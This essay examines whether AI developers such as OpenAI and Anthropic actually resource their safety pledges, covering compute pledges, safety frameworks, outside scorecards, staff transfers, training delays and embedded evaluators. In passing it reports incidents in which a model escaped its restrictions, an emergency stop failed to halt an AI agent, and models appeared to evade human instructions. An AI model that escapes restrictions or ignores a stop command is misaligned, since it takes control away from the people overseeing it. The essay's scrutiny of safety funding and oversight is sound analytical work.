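OpenAI needed researchers to design the experiments that would use the compute, but many of its safety researchers left. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI remained in August 2024. Kokotajlo had left in April and was critical of OpenAI, so his count is only a rough guide. But Goldman also named eight researchers who had left around the same time as Sutskever and Leike or later, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

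The closure didn't end all of the team's research. Kokotajlo said some former members had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI could therefore have continued to supply compute for superintelligence alignment after May 2024, but outsiders no longer had a single team whose allocation they could ask about.

OpenAI's priorities were also changing. Kahn writes that Altman and Greg Brockman, in their response to Leike's resignation, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. They could reasonably argue that researchers learn more from real models than from hypothetical ones. But the change moved safety work towards the company's next products, and that work fits OpenAI's 2024 account of the promise more easily than it fits the original wording.

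Altman defended his changing commitments in general terms in a New Yorker profile in April 2026. He said some people wanted a leader who would never change his mind, but that he worked in a field where "things change extremely quickly", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. New evidence can be a good reason to replace a research plan, but OpenAI could still have announced that it had changed the promise and reported how much compute it had supplied before the change.

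OpenAI is not known to have published how much compute it had secured by July 2023 or how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment, so outsiders can't check whether it is keeping its promise. The compute it moved to safety work in 2026 can't substitute for these figures, because outsiders don't know how much that work was already using or what share of it concerned superintelligence. The promised four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI could publish a final account then if its records distinguish this research from its other safety work.

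## Whether AI developers fund their other safety commitments

OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was unusual because it gave a number. In most of their other safety commitments, AI developers promise a kind of work, such as testing models or protecting them from theft, but don't say how many resources they will devote to it. Outsiders therefore can't compare the resources used with a promised amount. They can instead look at what companies write about resources in their policies, what researchers find when they look for evidence that the work was done, and what companies said in 2026 about moving staff from building models to making them safe.

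### Resources in the companies' own frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it looks for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In an earlier version, it estimated that the security standard for its more dangerous models would take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, including people in "security-adjacent" work. With the 5,300 or so people the company employed in September 2026, that would be:

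0.05 × 5,300 = 265 people, and 0.10 × 5,300 = 530 people

The estimate gives outsiders an idea of how big the job is, and it grows with the company, unlike the share of its 2023 compute that OpenAI pledged. But because it was a forecast rather than a minimum, Anthropic could have tried to meet the standard with 3 percent of its staff without breaking the policy. "Security-adjacent" could also cover many engineers.

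In the same version, Anthropic gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of overseeing the policy, including the allocation of sufficient resources. The role resembles that of an airline's accountable executive, who controls the money, but an officer who only oversees how money is allocated may have to ask a colleague for it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now relies on a roadmap of goals for improving safeguards and on periodic risk reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its models. Anthropic treats the goals as public targets and grades its own progress, so missing one doesn't break the policy. The company is not known to attach a headcount or an amount of compute to any of the goals, and the roadmap doesn't show whether the people working on them have enough compute.

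Outsiders check some of the risk reports. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined the part of Anthropic's August 2026 report that deals with AI systems doing AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Disagreements like this can affect spending, because if a company has to add a safeguard only after a model crosses a threshold, it can postpone the cost by dating the crossing later.

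The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The old promises indirectly guaranteed resources for safeguards because, like a compulsory review before release, they meant that finishing safeguards late could hold up a company's work. If a company may carry on because a rival has, it loses much less by finishing them late.

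OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are not known to specify staff numbers or a share of compute either. It is also unclear who at either company could insist on resources. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute wants them to give up that power. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives, and recommended appointing an executive risk officer.

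The frameworks are not the companies' only promises. Those that signed the EU's Code of Practice agreed there to provide appropriate resources, including compute.

### Checking the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 specific actions taken from the wording of the commitments. A company got a yes for an action if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained proof that it had taken that action, and a no otherwise.

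The average score was 53 percent, or about 16 of the 30 actions. OpenAI did best with 25 and Apple worst with 4, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The score covered three actions: securing the weights, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to the staff who need it. The average was 17 percent, or about 8 yes answers out of 48, and 11 companies had no yes answers.

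The public therefore had almost no way of checking this commitment a year and a half after most of the leading developers made it. The 11 companies may still have protected their models. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had chosen to publish, not leaks or press reports, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some of the signatories barely develop models, so they had little to protect.

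A "yes" score is also weak evidence that a company funded a commitment. The commitment that came closest to mentioning resources was a promise to empower "trust and safety teams". A company could score the point by publishing convincing material about such a team, then keep it after cutting the team's staff by half the following year. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, covering what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. In Boeing's case, prosecutors did not know whether the company would have spent the $455 million anyway.

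### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The 2026 index covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades. The results for five of the companies include:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
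| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of far more capable AI. It was the weakest area across the industry.

The Future of Life Institute's graders were unlikely to be lenient, since several have taken public positions on AI risk. David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Sneha Revanur runs a group that campaigns for regulation, and Stuart Russell directs a research centre devoted to keeping AI under human control. None of the seven graders works for a developer, and a panel of company engineers might have given higher grades. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades because the same people judged every company, though they may have favoured companies whose leaders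 share their worries.

The index is also of limited help in judging budgets, because none of its 37 indicators measures spending, headcount or compute. The institute's closest thing to a finding about resources was that it saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Both assessments measure what companies disclose, and their evidence ends before the summer of 2026. The Hugging Face breach came five weeks after the index's evidence cutoff.

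### Anthropic's November programme

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay describing the company's largest announced transfer of staff to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.

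Set against about 5,300 employees, 100 people are just under 2 percent. That is the wrong comparison for some purposes, because many employees work in sales, finance and other jobs from which nobody would move to alignment research. The earlier group came mainly from the teams that train models and run them for users. Moving people out of such teams changes the balance more than hiring does. If a developer has 1,000 people improving its models and 200 on safety, there are five of the former for each of the latter. Hiring 100 more safety staff lowers that to 3.3, and transferring 100 from the other side lowers it to 3:

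1,000 ÷ 300 = 3.3, and 900 ÷ 300 = 3

The figures come from Amodei, and no outsider is known to have checked them. He is better placed than anyone to know, but he also chose what to count. He counted alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, which together come close to the broad definition of safety. Protecting model weights from theft reduces a real danger, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. It is not known how many of the 100 will study the behaviour of future models, or how long they will stay.

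Some of the programme is harder to reverse than a staff move. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. It is also replacing outside software with its own. The company could quickly return an engineer to a product team, but it would gain little by dismantling a secure cluster it had already paid for.

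Amodei also reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number he described as representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Unlike the number of people transferred, this count is evidence that the work was done. It is weaker evidence of how much danger was removed, because one flaw that exposes the model weights matters more than thousands of trivial ones.

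### A delay of at least six weeks

Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, according to the essay, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

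Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap between two of them is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, so six weeks of progress in 2026 would equal about twelve at the old pace. Both comparisons probably exaggerate the loss, because Anthropic postponed pretraining of one model and could continue other work to improve its models.

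The delay also freed the compute Anthropic had planned to use for pretraining, because the company pays for most of its rented chips whether or not it uses them. If safety researchers got this compute, it helped them far more than 100 new colleagues would have, and if it went to customers during a shortage, the company recovered part of the cost of waiting. It is unclear from reports of the essay who got the chips, though that may be the most important fact about the delay for a company's safety budget.

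Two other measures affect what staff may do with finished models. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that reproduces Amodei's own posts. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it to research how to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards a legal speed limit.

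The waiting period doesn't apply to safety and security work once a model is cleared for internal use, so for up to two weeks safety researchers may have a better assistant than their colleagues who work on capabilities. This exemption reallocates an important resource without a budget decision. It is also automatic, so safety teams don't have to argue for early access to each model.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The effect would depend on how often a company trains such a model. With four a year:

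| Length of wait | Days a year on which the newest model is off limits to capability research |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 56 |
| 60 days | 240 |
| 90 days | 360 |

At 90 days, capability researchers would still have AI help, but nearly always from the previous model.

### What OpenAI did, and the figures that need confirming

OpenAI paused some training and expanded its monitoring in August because of the Hugging Face breach. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes a company statement that gives a more general reason: the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. That is true, but those risks were already growing before July.

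| Change | Part of the company affected | Length | Source of the figures | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | OpenAI | The Hugging Face breach |
| Anthropic's first transfer | Dozens of technical staff | Not reported | Amodei | Not reported |
| Anthropic's second transfer | More than 100 staff, about 2 percent of employees | Not reported | Amodei | A decision to raise its standards |
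| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of one model | At least six weeks | Amodei | The same decision |

Larger transfers were also reported in 2026, but the numbers are unconfirmed. OpenAI reportedly moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security. Mark Chen, who leads research there, reportedly told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10 percent of compute had moved to safety. Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers by August, which may be in addition to the dozens it took from its training teams.

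Even if the percentage were confirmed, the dollar amount would depend on which compute budget Chen meant. If he meant all of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, 5 to 10 percent would be $2.5 billion to $5 billion over a full year. If he meant only research compute, and research still takes about half of the total, it would be $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. A transfer that lasted only three months would be worth a quarter of either amount. If the transfer included the new monitoring, the monitoring alone could account for much of it.

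### Was it a plan or a reaction?

Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused Anthropic's delay. An earlier post by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, supports him. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic would announce new safety and security steps in the coming weeks (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026), so the company was preparing some kind of programme more than three weeks before the essay.

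But a plan can still be a response to events. ABC News notes that pressure on the industry had grown for months as AI models appeared to evade human instructions. Anthropic may have learned from OpenAI's accident and acted before its own next model could fail seriously, as a regulator would hope.

David Robinson, formerly OpenAI's safety transparency lead, left the company after more than three years. In an essay for The Atlantic, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues that OpenAI fixes safety problems only once they appear and that this approach makes failures certain. He cites the Hugging Face breach and a later case in which an emergency stop failed to halt an AI agent.

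The order of events in 2026 mostly supports him. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August and halted its most advanced training in September, both times after a model had escaped its restrictions. The emergency stop illustrates why resources alone aren't enough. A company can design, pay for and install a safeguard, satisfy every auditor about its funding, and still find out during an emergency that it doesn't work.

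OpenAI's later decisions fit Robinson's description less well. The safety reviews it introduced in November apply whether or not anything has gone wrong, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use the model. Robinson would presumably answer that both decisions came after the breach.

Many requirements in other industries also followed disasters, such as San Bruno and Three Mile Island. Robinson argues that AI developers could apply those lessons now by hiring safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation. He thinks the developers work with far less redundancy than those industries, although losing control of an AI system could do more harm than a meltdown. He also said he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but that the company moved too fast for this to be realistic. That is one former employee's judgement, but it matches the usual experience of people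 who ask a fast-growing organisation to slow down.

### Commercial motives

Other critics doubt the companies' reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the laws Amodei proposes. Freedom Bunker quotes him arguing that only the largest developers can afford the lawyers such rules would require, so they would end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", Tom's Hardware reports. Huang has his own interest in the matter because Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who would have to slow down.

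Anthropic had money to spare when it announced the programme, having gone public 11 days earlier and raised $81 billion. Investors did not punish the company for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to ABC News, although other news may have moved the price and one day's trading proves little.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly answers these critics. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also acknowledges that safety helps the company compete. He says many recruits join because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the employers they turned down, who then become more interested in adopting it.

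If he is right, a commercial motive can lead developers to fund safety work, but they will tend to fund the kind that recruits, customers and journalists notice. Announcing that 100 people have moved to safety attracts applicants, whereas giving a testing team all the chip-hours it planned for does not, because nobody outside the company hears about it. A developer that funded safety purely for its reputation would probably do well at transferring staff but poorly at routinely giving teams the resources they planned for. Published information shows far more about staff transfers than about whether teams receive those resources.

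The blogger thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, which seems fair on the evidence. He welcomes compulsory risk reports but expects that a determined company could produce an empty one. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

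### Money that leaves the company

Developers also fund safety research outside their own companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) to the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute runs to fund outside researchers. The grant would pay 15 people for a year at the $500,000 assumed earlier for each of the hypothetical developer's testers. At the same rate, the 100 people Anthropic transferred would cost $50 million a year. University researchers earn much less, so the grant would pay for more than 15 of them.

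The grant is much smaller than the transfer, but OpenAI can't take the money back when a product is late. The recipients can also confirm how much they received, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's word. Researchers outside OpenAI are freer to publish results that embarrass the company.

Outside researchers usually lack access. A university researcher may have to study an older or smaller model with a few dozen chips, while an engineer who moves from Anthropic's pretraining team to its alignment work already knows how the company's newest models are made. Grants are a cheaper way for a developer to get good publicity than funding safety work internally, but the two pay for different research, and a company could not replace one with the other.

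### What the embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. In November OpenAI agreed the first phase of its own scheme with four outside groups.

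Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops and desks, and about the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment staff, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs approval to publish.

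Evaluators may not be able to see budgets, even though budgets are not on the list of forbidden subjects. The people who assess a model's risks have little reason to see what another team requested and received, so evaluators with the same access might not see it either. Anthropic names compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and gives this as a reason for having evaluators, who can examine such data and report their conclusions.

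METR has already done something similar with compute. Between August and October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a project that McCandlish says was separate from the embedded scheme. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on training compute and headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks.

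*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a conclusion that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration. This conclusion could be made public without revealing how much compute Anthropic has. An evaluator could report on safety budgets in the same way, for instance by stating that testing teams received 80 percent of their planned chip-hours in the last quarter.

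METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from the same project, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. Concern about helping other developers is a respectable reason to withhold a training method, but it would be much less convincing if applied to the share of promised resources that a safety team received, since a competitor would learn nothing from that figure about how to build a better model.

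The evaluators also have limited time, and there is one evaluator for nearly 900 employees. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people reading everything a risk team reads would have little time to run their own tests. The evaluators will probably, and understandably, look at dangerous models before budgets.

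The evaluators' independence is incomplete but reasonable. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, though developers give it free access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. thezvi concludes that the developers are doing something useful but giving less than the full access they promised because they have trade secrets to protect.

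No evaluator is known to have compared the resources a safety team was due to receive with those it got. METR could ask Anthropic for both figures. If Anthropic supplied them but redacted the comparison, METR could publicly disclose the redaction, and employees, investors and regulators would know what to ask about.
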